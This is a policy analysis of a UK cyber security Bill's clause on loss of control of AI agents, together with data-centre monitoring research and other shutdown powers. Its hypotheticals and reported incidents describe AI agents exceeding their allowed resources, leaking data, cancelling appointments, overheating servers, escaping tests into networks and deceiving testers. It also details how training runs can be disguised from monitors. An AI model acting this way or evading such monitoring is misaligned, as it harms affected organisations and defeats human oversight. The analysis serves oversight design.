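| Account and usage records | Tenants' contracts and electricity use | Customers' identities, machines rented and hours used | Accounts of staff and any customers |
| Prompts and outputs | No | Normally no | Yes, if it keeps them |
| Model weights | No | On its machines, but it normally cannot inspect them | Yes |
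| Test results | No | No | Yes |

A colocation operator meters the electricity it sells to its tenants, which gives it some idea of what they are doing. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the sector's power problems, describes training as keeping thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months. When many of the chips go idle together, a site's power use can drop within seconds towards 20–25% of its maximum. Power use varies more randomly during inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. But the operator has no passwords for its tenants' machines, and its meters cannot show whose model is running or what the model has been asked to do.

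A cloud provider knows more. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that cloud providers help regulate AI much as banks help stop money laundering. Providers would keep records, verify customers' identities and activities, and cut off customers who broke the rules. Most of the necessary information already existed. From privacy policies and six interviews with providers, they found that providers routinely record who rents which machines and for how long, along with power use and traffic between machines. Some also record how hard each chip is working. Providers typically cannot inspect a customer's code or data, because they design their services to prevent it.

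If the provider instead runs a model itself and sells the answers, prompts pass through its own software. It could read them unless its contracts or the design of the service prevented this.

A developer that runs its own site can see everything listed in the table, but the people who run the building may not work with the people who test the models. The developer may also have access to records that nobody has read, as Anthropic found when its first search missed the fourth break-in.

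### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Cloud customers commonly encrypt data when it is stored and when it travels over a network. But an ordinary computer has to decrypt the data to work on it, so someone with full control of the machine could in principle read it then.

Confidential computing protects data during this last stage. The chip sets aside an area, called a trusted execution environment, and hides its contents from the rest of the machine, including the software the cloud provider controls. The chip can also issue a signed statement of which program is running there. A customer can check this statement before handing over the key.

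This changes nothing for a colocation operator, which could not see the data anyway. A cloud provider can no longer look inside a customer's machine when something seems wrong, but it still has its account, usage and traffic records.

The same technology could give regulators new information. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought it was not yet possible to verify details of a customer's work, such as the training data, without seeing the code or data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that confidential computing could let customers prove specific facts about their work while keeping the rest secret. This suits facts that can be defined in advance, such as which model is running. Proving that an agent had stayed within its instructions would be much harder, because those instructions are often vague and the agent may break them in ways nobody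 anticipated.

### Telling training from other work

Researchers use the term "workload classification" for working out what kind of job a computer is doing. Heim and colleagues thought cloud providers could probably do this for very large training runs. They cited software that recognised types of AI work with 95% accuracy, but warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error led to a report to a regulator. Three studies from 2026 have since tested the idea with signals taken at different distances from the chip.

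Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 different jobs on nine types of chip. The jobs included training, inference and unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing. Their software identified training with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other jobs. It was much less accurate on the hardest of the deliberately disguised jobs. A cloud provider could use this method on its customers, who usually do not control the underlying machine. However, the provider could falsify the readings, so a regulator could not rely on the method to check the provider.

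An outside instrument avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 AI chip and took 10 million readings a second. From 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, they separated training, inference and non-AI jobs with 97% accuracy, even for models new to the software. Training was easiest to identify when the chip updated the model's weights.

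They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28–69%. They tested their software on each disguise after training it on the others, and it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed small updates to the model with ordinary inference, and the software caught it only 48–88% of the time until they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update. The experiment used only one chip, and a colocation operator could not attach such a probe without opening its tenant's equipment.

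The operator could, however, install a better meter on its own supply. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for a repeating pattern in a whole site's power use. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The length of this cycle drifts, so the method tracks it over time instead of looking for a fixed frequency. With at least two readings a second, it detected 96% or more of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It still worked when training accounted for only a fifth of the power used for AI work, which matters in a building with several tenants.

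Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle was effective. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of the runs. In a small training experiment, this form of disguise needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. All the power data came from a computer model, however, and nobody has yet shown that the monitoring works as well in a real building.

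These methods could help enforce a rule that companies must declare large training runs. They would do little to detect an AI model incident, because they show what kind of work a chip is doing, not whether a model is following its instructions. For example, the hospital's booking agent would use much the same power to cancel an appointment as to confirm one.

Network traffic is more promising when a customer has declared that its training machines are offline. Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs to have little contact with outside networks. A cloud provider that saw machines declared offline sending data to the internet would have good reason to contact the customer, though it might miss a small leak.

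### An AI site in Surrey

At Longcross in Surrey, different companies run the building, the computers and the models. Ark Data Centres develops and operates the campus, and Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, owns the computers. BeBeez's *Nebius launches Nvidia GPU cluster in London, UK* (2025) reported a first installation of 126 racks in three halls. The customers due to use it included Prima Mente, which trains biological models to study brain diseases. Mitchell's *Nebius fills Ark's Longcross data centre to capacity* (2026) reported that Nebius had filled the building by June 2026. The campus had 16 megawatts in operation, well above the Bill's 1-megawatt threshold. CoreWeave, another AI cloud company, has similarly installed its machines in Digital Realty's site in Crawley and Global Switch's in London Docklands.

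Under the Bill, Ark would report to Ofcom, and Nebius would report to the Information Commission. Prima Mente would not have any duties just because it trains models.

Suppose Prima Mente gives an AI agent access to its Nebius account and tells it to run an experiment on ten machines. The agent rents 40 instead, and copies unpublished data to a public website so that another program can use it. Prima Mente would probably find out first, because its engineers can read the agent's log and would wonder where the extra results came from. Nebius would see a customer using four times as many machines and sending out a lot of data, but a growing business might do the same. Ark would see slightly more power going to a building that Nebius fills.

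The model behind the agent might not be at Longcross. If Prima Mente used a model that its developer provides over the internet, it would run in a data centre the developer chose, possibly abroad. The developer would have the prompts unless it had agreed not to keep them. If Prima Mente had downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can copy and run, the developer would know nothing about the incident.

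The business using an agent may also hear about a problem from its customers. In June, Nebius (2026) announced that the financial company Revolut was using its services to run agents that prevent financial crime, but did not name the site. If one of those agents started blocking legitimate payments, customers would complain to Revolut long before anyone at the data centre noticed.

### Contracts and legal duties

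The simplest remedy is a contract. Ark could require Nebius to report certain AI incidents, and Nebius could put a matching term in its customer agreements. Heim and colleagues suggested that cloud providers could add safety conditions to their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for legislation.

Each contract in the chain adds delay. If Prima Mente discovered the incident on Monday and each company had 24 hours to tell the next, Nebius might hear on Tuesday and Ark on Wednesday. If Ark then had 24 hours to notify Ofcom, the regulator might not know until Thursday. Ark would have to report the event only if it met the Bill's definition of a data-centre incident, and a contract cannot change that definition.

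Operators also have little reason to ask for this information. The Bill's deadline runs from when an operator becomes aware of an incident, so a contract that makes it aware of more incidents can only add to its duties. Such a contract would also be awkward to enforce, since few operators would evict a tenant that fills a whole building for reporting an incident late. A narrower clause would be more useful. It could require tenants to report anything that threatens the operator's own systems and to name someone the operator can reach at any hour.

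A legal duty on cloud providers would fall one step closer to the customer running the AI than a duty on data-centre operators. Under the process that Heim and colleagues outlined, a provider would identify which of its machines could train the most advanced models. It would then check the identity of anyone renting them, ask what the machines were for and compare the answer with the technical records. If an AI agent broke into a hospital from rented machines, the provider could also use those records to trace the machines to a customer, even if it had never seen the agent's prompts.

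A customer can avoid these checks by dividing its work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classification becomes less accurate when a customer splits training across several providers, and that a customer refused by one provider can go to another. The checks are also weaker when a company such as Google is both the cloud provider and the developer, because it would be checking its own statements.

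A duty on developers would reach the companies that hold the test results and, when they run the model themselves, usually the prompts and outputs. It would work well for incidents during testing, such as the break-ins of 2026. A duty that applied only to developers would miss incidents involving an open-weight model running on someone else's computers, because only the organisation using the agent is likely to have the evidence.

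### Confidentiality, cost and false alarms

Cloud customers store patient records and trade secrets on rented machines, and many would object if the provider had to read their prompts. Heim and colleagues replied that a provider can estimate the type and amount of work from non-confidential information. That is a good answer for training runs, but someone has to examine an agent's actions to know whether it has misbehaved. They can do this without keeping the data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that automatically monitors for misuse and retains no customer data.

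Physical measurements also carry privacy risks. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used signals leaking from computers to recover the design and weights of AI models. A regulator that wanted only to detect training should therefore prefer a slow meter for the whole building to a fast probe on each chip.

The slow meter would also be cheaper. Chip probes would require access to every monitored machine, and the regulator would probably have to be on site continuously. Collecting built-in chip readings adds almost nothing to a job's running time, whereas Rahman and Tajdari point out that a more detailed monitoring tool adds at least 1,200%. The larger expense would probably be staff to investigate alarms.

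There could be many false alarms. Suppose a cloud provider runs 1,000 jobs, of which 50 are training. At the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, the software would flag about 49 of the 50 training jobs and 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. A building's power meter with a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period would produce about three false alarms a day at a site doing no large-scale training.

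Longer observation reduces false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues had only three in 2,000 simulated days when they combined a full day of readings. But other equipment or software with a regular cycle can look like training however long it is observed. A provider should therefore ask the customer for an explanation before it reports anything, and the reporting deadline should allow time for this. NIS2's deadline would, because it runs from "a reasonable degree of certainty". If the deadline ran from the first alarm, most reports to regulators would be about ordinary work.

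## What would the UK clause on loss of control of AI agents add?

The clause would let ministers make regulations about compromised systems where the cause is, or may be, a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. Those regulations could require companies to keep an agent's records, warn other organisations and give investigators access to their files. The clause would not, by itself, place a duty on anyone. The government tabled it on 19 October 2026, after resisting other proposals on AI in February and September.

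### How the government changed course

At the end of a Commons committee sitting on the Bill on 5 February, the Conservative science spokesman Ben Spencer moved a group of amendments on machine learning that another MP, Iqbal Mohamed, had tabled. Spencer told the committee he had not spoken to Mohamed about their precise purpose, according to the transcript in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026).

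When deciding whether an incident was significant, an organisation would have had to consider whether the incident involved "failure modes not previously observed in the relevant sector" in which a machine-learning system played a material part. Such failures would have counted even if someone had prevented the harm. The organisation's full notification would also have had to describe the AI systems and their part in the incident. The last amendment would have given the National Cyber Security Centre 72 hours to pass technical information to the AI Security Institute.

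The first time a hospital's booking agent cancelled hundreds of appointments, for example, the novelty would have been a reason to report it. The same failure at another hospital a month later would not have been novel, although regulators would want to know that the problem was spreading. Hospitals would also have struggled to judge whether an incident was novel, because each sees only its own incidents.

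Spencer presented the amendments as a way to collect data. He said criminals could already buy hacking software and were using AI to probe systems, but he did not know how large the problem was in Britain. His argument was about attackers who use AI, but the amendments' wording would also have covered a company's own AI failing without any attacker.

Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, replied that the Bill was "technology-agnostic". It did not single out any other source of risk for reporting, and he thought naming AI would give it undue priority. The government was dealing with AI risks "primarily at the point of use" and through the AI Security Institute. Spencer withdrew the amendment.

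Narayan's argument is stronger against the new test of significance than against the extra details in the notification. Treating an incident as more serious because it involved AI favours one risk over others, whereas asking a company to mention the AI does not, and officials need that information to count AI incidents. The campaign group PauseAI UK had also sought changes to the clauses on reporting and information sharing. In written evidence published by UK Parliament, it ranked the handling of incident intelligence among its most urgent concerns.

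In the summer, the peers Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed bringing AI companies themselves under the Bill by adding "an AI product or service" to its definition of a digital service, alongside search engines. In their explanatory statement, they described this as a way to find out whether the definition already included generative AI models and agents. Read literally, the amendment would have covered a spam filter as well as the most powerful chatbot. It might not have covered a model still in testing, because nobody was yet offering it as a product.

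Another proposal on the August list of amendments would have made regulated AI services prove that they could neither carry out nor support attacks on critical infrastructure, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026). This would be very hard to prove, because tests can show that a model can attack a power station but cannot rule out every way a user might get it to do so.

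In early September, ministers told the Lords Grand Committee, which examines a bill in detail without voting, that AI developers should stay outside the Bill. This was consistent with Narayan's preference for dealing with AI where people use it. A hospital is responsible for its own systems, regardless of who trained the model it connects to them.

However, the government had given a reason for regulating IT contractors that could also apply to AI companies. In a Lords debate in July, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the minister said these contractors had "deep access into their customers' systems", which made them an attractive entry point for disruption. An agent using a hospital's account has similar access. The comparison is weaker for a developer that only supplies the model, because the hospital or its software company decides what the agent can reach.

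The government's position was already shifting. On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Three days later, Narayan warned MPs that frontier AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all disclosed further incidents that month.

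On 12 October Narayan, by then a more senior minister, announced that the government was considering changes to the Bill. He named no particular incident in his statement. He argued that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own systems. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release issued the same day, described loss of control as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. It warned that an incident involving agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

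The government tabled its clause a week later, and peers agreed to it on 26 October. Narayan had called the Bill technology-agnostic eight months earlier, but it now had a clause specific to AI. The clause went further than Mohamed's amendments, which would have changed what organisations reported but created no new powers to investigate.

### What the clause would let ministers do

The clause applies to a compromise that "is or may be attributable to" loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. The words "may be" matter because the cause of an incident is often unclear for days. Hugging Face, for instance, could not tell at first which model was behind the July intrusion. Under the clause, a reasonable possibility of loss of control would probably be enough for a regulator to act, whereas a regulator that had to prove it first might have to wait for the developer to come forward.

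Oversight and control are alternatives in the clause. An agent may be one that would stop when told, but that is little use if nobody is watching it. The break-ins that Anthropic found in July had gone unnoticed for up to three months, which is a failure of oversight whether or not the models would have stopped when told.

Regulations under the clause could provide for inspections, the seizure of documents, tests, interviews and penalties. Inspectors can already enter a regulated organisation's premises, remove documents, take statements and carry out tests under the 2018 Regulations. The new regulations could apply such powers to a different kind of incident and perhaps to different companies.

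In the hospital case, an investigator could interview whoever wrote the agent's instructions, copy its log and rerun the agent in a duplicate of the booking system. Because an AI model can respond differently to the same instructions, the investigator might have to run the agent hundreds of times to find out whether the mass cancellation was a fluke or something it did regularly.

Ministers would also define the terms, including "AI agent", in regulations. A broad definition, such as software that takes actions towards a goal, could include a script that copies files to a backup server every night. A definition limited to systems built on large language models could miss another kind of agent that controls a data centre's cooling. Leaving the definition to regulations would let ministers revise it as the technology changes, without another Act. But it also meant peers had to approve the clause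 without knowing exactly which systems it would cover.

### The four measures the government plans

The government intends to use the power for security requirements, notice to affected organisations, preservation of evidence and expert review, according to its factsheet *Agentic AI resilience measures*, updated on 3 November.

Regulated organisations already have to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, so a hospital that gave an agent unrestricted access to its records might be breaking the existing rules. Specific security requirements would make this clearer. The National Cyber Security Centre's August advice on agents would be an obvious starting point for them. Under such requirements, the hospital might limit the booking agent to 20 cancellations a day without staff approval.

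Requiring companies to notify affected organisations could fill a gap in the Bill. Its duty to warn covers only a company's own customers, but an agent can harm organisations that have no contract with anyone involved. The malicious package that Anthropic's model published ran on 15 systems whose owners had nothing to do with the test. To help organisations like these, a company would have to warn everyone it knew the agent had reached, including unregulated businesses, as soon as it had identified them.

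Preserving evidence is urgent because digital records can disappear quickly. When a job ends, a company may delete the rented machine it ran on, and the machine's logs may go too. Inspectors can already order a regulated organisation to leave material undisturbed, but little may be left by the time an inspection starts. A preservation duty that began automatically when the organisation discovered the incident would save some of those records. It would not help where records were never kept, and some AI services keep no prompts or outputs as a matter of policy. To cover those services, ministers would have to require them to keep records before any incident, which customers with confidential data would probably oppose.

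The Bill as introduced does not require a final report, and expert review could make up for that. Under NIS2, the company writes its own final report. An outside reviewer would be more willing to conclude that the company had ignored an obvious warning, and could compare incidents at different organisations. Narayan said he wanted AI incidents to be properly understood "so lessons are shared". For that to happen, the reviewer would have to publish the findings or at least circulate them to other operators.

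Choosing a reviewer could be awkward. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and already tests the most advanced models. But in July, models in one of its own tests attacked networks without permission, and the institute could not credibly review that incident itself.

None of the four measures creates a general duty to report near misses, although near misses were the first example Narayan gave on 12 October. Another part of the Bill would require data-centre operators to report them, but a hospital whose staff stopped the booking agent after two cancellations would have no such duty.

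### Consultation and votes

Ministers must consult before they make the regulations, and both Houses must then approve a draft. Under this "affirmative" procedure, MPs and peers can accept or reject the draft but cannot amend it, and they very rarely reject one. If the Bill became law in December, and ministers opened a 12-week consultation in February 2027 and then took four months to finish the text, Parliament could not vote until about September.

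Another government change to the Bill may be as useful for some AI incidents. It would broaden the kinds of data compromise that organisations must consider when deciding whether to report, as MLex noted in August. If an agent posted a regulated company's confidential files on a public website, the company would have to take the leak into account whether or not anyone had lost control of the agent.

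### Which incidents would it cover?

The answers in the table are based on the assumption that the clause covers a compromised system only if a regulated organisation relies on it for its service, as in the rest of the regime. Ministers' definitions could change several of these answers.

| Case | Compromised system? | Oversight or control lost? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data-centre operator's own agent lets a hall overheat | Yes, the operator's | Yes | Probably |
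| A tenant's agent unlocks the operator's doors | Yes, the operator's | Yes, by the tenant | Probably |
| A hospital's booking agent cancels appointments | Arguable | Arguable | Unclear |
| A model escapes a test and enters a water company's network | Yes, the water company's | Probably | Probably |
| A model escapes a test and enters a furniture manufacturer's network | Yes, but not a regulated one | Probably | Probably not |
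| A criminal directs an agent to attack a hospital | Yes, the hospital's | No, if the criminal stays in control | Only while the cause is uncertain |
| A test shows that a model deceives its overseers | No | Arguable | No |

The overheating hall is the clearest case. Suppose a data-centre operator lets an agent run its chillers and tells it to cut the electricity bill. The agent lets the temperature rise until the customers' servers shut down. The operator is a regulated company, and both the cooling controls and the agent are its own. It would probably have to report the outage anyway, but the new measures could also require it to keep the agent's log and let experts examine what went wrong.

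If a tenant runs an agent on its own servers, the operator would not normally have duties under the clause, because the operator's service does not rely on those servers. The operator could have duties, as the victim, if the agent gets into the software that controls the building's doors. The operator never controlled the agent, but the natural reading of the clause is that a loss of control by anyone is enough. The operator could preserve its door records, but would need the tenant to provide the agent's log.

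The booking agent is a harder case, partly because the hospital could argue that the cancellations were authorised and its records accurate. It could also argue that it never lost control, since it could have closed the agent's account at any time. A regulator might reply that nobody was watching while the agent cancelled several hundred appointments. But if the hospital had never monitored the agent, it could answer that it had no oversight to lose. Ministers should rule out this defence by defining loss of oversight to include a failure to establish any. Otherwise a hospital that never monitored its agent would have a better defence than one that set up monitoring and let it lapse.

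### Would AI developers be covered?

Training a model would not make a developer a "regulated person", the term for an organisation with duties under the amended Regulations. A developer could be one for other reasons, such as selling cloud computing or owning a UK data centre of at least 10 megawatts. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that a developer could also come within the Bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. This is possible, but a regulator would first have to designate the developer.

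Smith includes developers of open-weight models, but investigating one might achieve little. The developer could answer questions about how it trained and tested the model, but would have no record of what the agent did.

The position of developers matters most when a model escapes a test. Suppose the malicious package from Anthropic's test had run on a British water company's computer, and the model had used stolen credentials to go further into the company's network, compromising its system. Anthropic could argue that it had not lost control in the ordinary sense, because the model was following instructions to attack a target and a human error had left the internet connection open. But nobody noticed the intrusion at the time, and "oversight or control" probably covers that.

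The regulator could then require the water company to preserve evidence and submit to expert review. The company's records of the stolen credentials and the intruder's connections could show reviewers how the model got in, but only Anthropic would have a record of the model's reasoning. Unless the regulations applied to developers as well as victims, reviewers would depend on Anthropic's cooperation to explain why the model had tried to break in.

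A model might escape without getting into anyone else's systems, as one of OpenAI's apparently did on 20 September. The clause could then apply if the model was running in a large UK data centre that its developer owned, but probably not if the developer was renting space, even though the risk to the public would be the same.

If a model deceived its testers and nothing else went wrong, the clause would not apply, wherever the model was running, because no system would have been compromised. There is a good argument that the testers would have lost oversight, since they could no longer trust what the model told them, but the clause also requires a compromised system. The words "may be attributable to" allow for doubt only about what caused the compromise.

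The test results could still matter later. If the developer released the model and it went on to damage a hospital's systems, reviewers would want to know whether the results had shown any warning signs. If the duty to preserve evidence began only when the damage occurred, results from a year earlier might already be gone.

### Is the clause too broad, too narrow or too rushed?

Smith objects that the clause would give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and punish those that refused to comply. The government says it wants to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, and will work out the details with technical experts and the operators affected. Smith is right that ministers would have wide discretion over which companies to include and what to require of them. They would have less discretion over when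 to use the powers, because there must be a compromise with a possible link to an AI agent. They could not order a general inspection of an AI company just because its models had raised concerns.

Rules for agents could also hinder cyber defence. Smith gives the example of a flaw in PHP that came to light in October through OpenAI's tools. Experts estimate that 70% of websites use this programming language. According to Narayan, two government pilots used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of government code. This work would be much slower if the regulations required a person to approve every action an agent took. That is a good reason to write the security requirements carefully, but it is not an argument against preserving evidence after an incident.

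On 16 November, three weeks after peers agreed to the AI clause, the Lords National Resilience Committee said the Bill's "scope is limited" and urged ministers to widen cyber-security regulation. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that the committee also wanted regulators to have enough resources to enforce the rules. Its criticism was about cyber security in general, but expert reviews of AI incidents would also need scarce specialists.

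For AI, the main gap is dangerous behaviour that has not yet compromised anything. The government relies on the AI Security Institute to find such behaviour by testing models before release, and Narayan said the institute was evaluating the latest ones, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Such testing could catch a deceptive model that the clause would miss. But he also described weeks of talks with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" for the institute. That access depends on continued cooperation, and the clause would not replace it if a company withdrew.

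The objection about scrutiny is the strongest. Peers agreed to the clause a week after the government tabled it. Parliament's page on the Bill lists about 40 written submissions to the Commons committee in February, and reports in July from the Lords committees on the constitution and on delegated powers. All of these predate the clause. Smith's description of ministers acting "quietly" is a little unfair, because they had told both Houses a week before tabling it that changes were likely, though without mentioning seizing documents or imposing penalties.

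Ministers can reply that consultation and the later votes will provide further scrutiny. Consultation should improve the technical details, but the votes are a weaker safeguard because an MP who opposed only one of the four measures could not remove it from the draft. A requirement to review the law regularly would have helped with a clause drafted this quickly. Peers defeated the government in October to add regular reviews to the Bill, and again to add a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security.

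Smith expected 26 October to be the only real chance to examine the AI clause in either House. The Lords' changes did go before MPs on 24 November, but MPs had one day for all of them. The recorded vote that day on Lords Amendment 108 was almost certainly not about the AI clause, because Labour MPs voted to reject the amendment and ministers had no reason to oppose a clause they had written. It more likely concerned one of the two October defeats. When the Bill returns to the Lords on 7 December, peers can consider only the points on which the two Houses still disagree.

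## What other powers could reach AI developers or shut systems down?

The clause on AI agents mainly covers what happens after a compromise, and the government does not plan to use it to order anyone to switch a model off. Other parts of the Bill could bring a developer under the regime before a compromise, and MPs and peers proposed several more such provisions. Except for the amendments, clause numbers and legal tests here follow the Bill as introduced.

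### Designating a developer as a critical supplier

Clause 12 lets a regulator designate a company as a critical supplier, and that company could be an AI developer. The company must meet all of these conditions:

- it supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the regulator supervises
- it relies on network and information systems to do so
- an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the customer's regulated service
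- the disruption would probably do significant harm to the economy or to everyday life in the UK.

The customer's regulator decides. This is Ofgem, acting with ministers, for an electricity company in Great Britain, and Ofcom for a data centre.

Suppose an electricity network company uses a hosted AI model to work out how to reroute power after a fault. If its engineers could do the same job by hand with a few minutes' delay, losing the model would not cause significant disruption, and Ofgem would have no case. Ofgem would have a strong case if the company had cut so many control-room staff that it could not restore power to a city without the model. If the company used the model only to answer customers' emails, Ofgem would have no grounds.

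The word "directly" excludes many developers. If the network company gets the model through a cloud provider or a software firm, that intermediary is the direct supplier. In the UK Parliament's amendment list of 28 August, Lord Arbuthnot and Lord Clement-Jones proposed covering companies that supply "through one or more intermediaries", if the essential service materially depends on them. Even this would probably not cover the developer of an open-weight model, because a failure of the developer's own systems no longer affects the network company once it has downloaded the model.

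A data-centre operator might use an AI model to run its chillers. Ofcom could designate the model's developer under clause 12 if losing the model could shut down the data halls, but a well-designed site would fall back on ordinary controls. Clause 12 would not apply to a developer that only rents space in the building, however powerful its model, because that developer is the operator's customer, not its supplier.

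Lord Ravensdale proposed making designation harder. His amendment, in UK Parliament's list of 26 August, would stop a regulator from designating a supplier solely because one operator used it. The regulator would have to consider how many operators relied on the supplier, how easily they could replace it and whether they could manage the risk by contract. This would focus regulators on models used across an industry. It would also make it harder to designate a supplier used by only one network company, even if that company served a whole region.

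The government sees clause 12 as a way to fill gaps in the regime case by case. Narayan told MPs that regulators could use it for some critical data centres below the megawatt threshold, as Parallel Parliament records. It would fill only a small gap for AI developers. Designation alone creates no duty to report, so ministers would have to set the duties in regulations. Those duties would naturally concern the systems used to supply the network company, whereas the 2026 break-ins began in test environments.

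The conditions also apply more easily to a model that stops working than to one that keeps working but makes reckless decisions. A regulator could argue that reckless rerouting affects the "operation" of a system, which the Bill's definition of an incident includes. But the affected systems must be ones the developer relies on, and those might work perfectly while the customer's network fails.

### Treating an AI product as a digital service

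Some AI companies may already provide one of the three "relevant digital services" in the 2018 Regulations. A hosted model is arguably a cloud service, and a chatbot might count as a search engine, which the Regulations define as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns links. This definition fits fairly well for a chatbot that searches the web and links to its sources, but not for one that answers only from its training. The Information Commission would decide first whether a service is covered, and the courts would settle any dispute.

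Baroness Kidron's amendment, which ministers resisted, would have removed the doubt by adding AI products and services to the list. In the 14 August version, she asked only about large language models and chatbots. By 26 August she had added AI agents.

On its own, the amendment would have required a large enough AI company to register, secure the systems behind its product and report significant incidents affecting them, as a search engine must. It would not have required the company to make its model behave in any particular way. Small firms would usually have been exempt, although Kidron also proposed letting the Information Commission or the AI Security Institute bring a small firm under the rules if it posed a disproportionate risk.

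A linked clause on "red lines" would have gone much further. Together with the other amendment, it would have turned a duty to secure computers into a licensing system for AI models. Any AI product that counted as a relevant digital service would have needed the institute's approval before its UK release. The company would have had to show, among other things, that the product could not evade shutdown, replicate itself in ways that endangered data, or help hostile groups develop chemical weapons for attacks on infrastructure.

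Licensing could catch a dangerous model before it did any harm, which none of the ordinary duties can do. But it might also lead a developer to release its model in Britain months late, or not at all. In December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, raised a similar objection to AI legislation in general, telling the BBC that a UK law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026).

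### The general power to make regulations

Clause 29 lets the Secretary of State make regulations about the security and resilience of the network and information systems that essential activities rely on. Clause 24 lets ministers add an activity to the list of essential activities if it is essential to the economy or to the day-to-day functioning of society.

Running a widely used model could meet that test one day. If hospitals, banks and councils all depended on the same model, losing it would disrupt daily life. Training a new model would be much harder to fit within the test, because the public would not notice if training stopped for a month.

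Ministers have so far taken a narrow view of what is essential. In January, one told MPs that the regime covered sectors where a failure posed an "imminent threat to life". Westminster Brief's transcript of the June debate shows an MP quoting that phrase while arguing that food supply should be included. In Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting)*, the Conservative MP Lincoln Jopp asked for the logic behind the list and suggested that the pandemic was a fairly good guide to what is essential. The government would find it awkward to include AI training while leaving out supermarkets.

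Ministers might achieve more by using clause 29 to regulate organisations that use AI. The Bill's definition of a "security or operational compromise" includes anything that compromises the "functionality or reliability" of a system. The failure of the hospital's booking agent is hard to fit into the 2018 definition of an incident, but it arguably made the booking system unreliable. Regulations could require hospitals to report such failures without placing a duty on the developer. The regulations could not easily cover a chatbot that explained how to make a poison, or a model that deceived its testers, because neither puts an essential system at risk.

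A power this broad needs checks. Lord Clement-Jones proposed that ministers hold an open public consultation, normally of at least eight weeks, before using it. UK Parliament's list of 4 September shows that he also took up a recommendation from the Lords committee on delegated powers, which objected to a provision that would let ministers use regulations to change how Parliament scrutinises codes of practice.

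Courts can also quash regulations that go beyond the purpose Parliament set. A minister who relied on clause 29 as it stood to close a data centre would risk losing in court, which may be why supporters of a shutdown power wanted to write that power into the Bill.

### National-security directions

Part 4 of the Bill lets the Secretary of State give orders to individual organisations. Clause 43 applies when a compromise of an organisation's systems, or the threat of one, creates a risk to national security. The Secretary of State must also consider the order necessary and proportionate. As introduced, the clause covered only organisations that the Bill already regulated.

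In August the government proposed extending it to other organisations that carry on essential activities or provide "essential goods or services", meaning those an essential activity needs to avoid a risk of disruption. It also proposed vendor-related directions, a new kind of order for risks that come from a supplier's products. These could require an organisation to stop using a product, remove it, or appoint an approved security expert.

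The August wording is not limited to suppliers with links to hostile states, although the government was thinking mainly of them. A minister could order every electricity company in a specified group to disconnect a particular AI agent from its control systems, wherever the agent's developer is based. The minister would have to consult the recipient and the developer where practicable, unless doing so would harm national security.

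This is probably the Bill's most practical power for removing a dangerous model from essential services. It works through British customers, so it does not require a developer in California to co-operate. It could also give ministers part of what they wanted in September, when Howse reported that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that threatened national security. But the model would keep running for everyone else, and the power could not be used for a local failure, such as the cancelled appointments at one hospital.

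A minister could give a clause 43 direction directly to a developer if the developer was a regulated organisation or ministers had specified it as a provider of essential services. The direction would have to concern systems that the developer used for the relevant activity. Suppose a developer owned a large UK data centre, and a model there broke through its controls and took over other servers. Ministers could arguably order the developer to switch off the compromised systems, because they would be its own. If the developer instead rented space from a colocation operator, a direction to the operator could cover the power, cooling and doors, but probably not the developer's servers, because the operator does not rely on them to provide its service.

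In urgent cases, ministers could make regulations specifying new organisations without asking Parliament first, but the regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. Longer parliamentary breaks would not count towards the 28 days.

Parliament would see less of the vendor-related directions than of clause 43 directions, which clause 55 generally requires ministers to lay before it. For the vendor-related ones, the government proposed publishing a notice with a summary and reasons. Ministers could remove anything from the notice that would harm national security or do unreasonable commercial damage. An annual report would give the number of directions and the kinds of services affected. Ministers could also order recipients to keep a direction secret.

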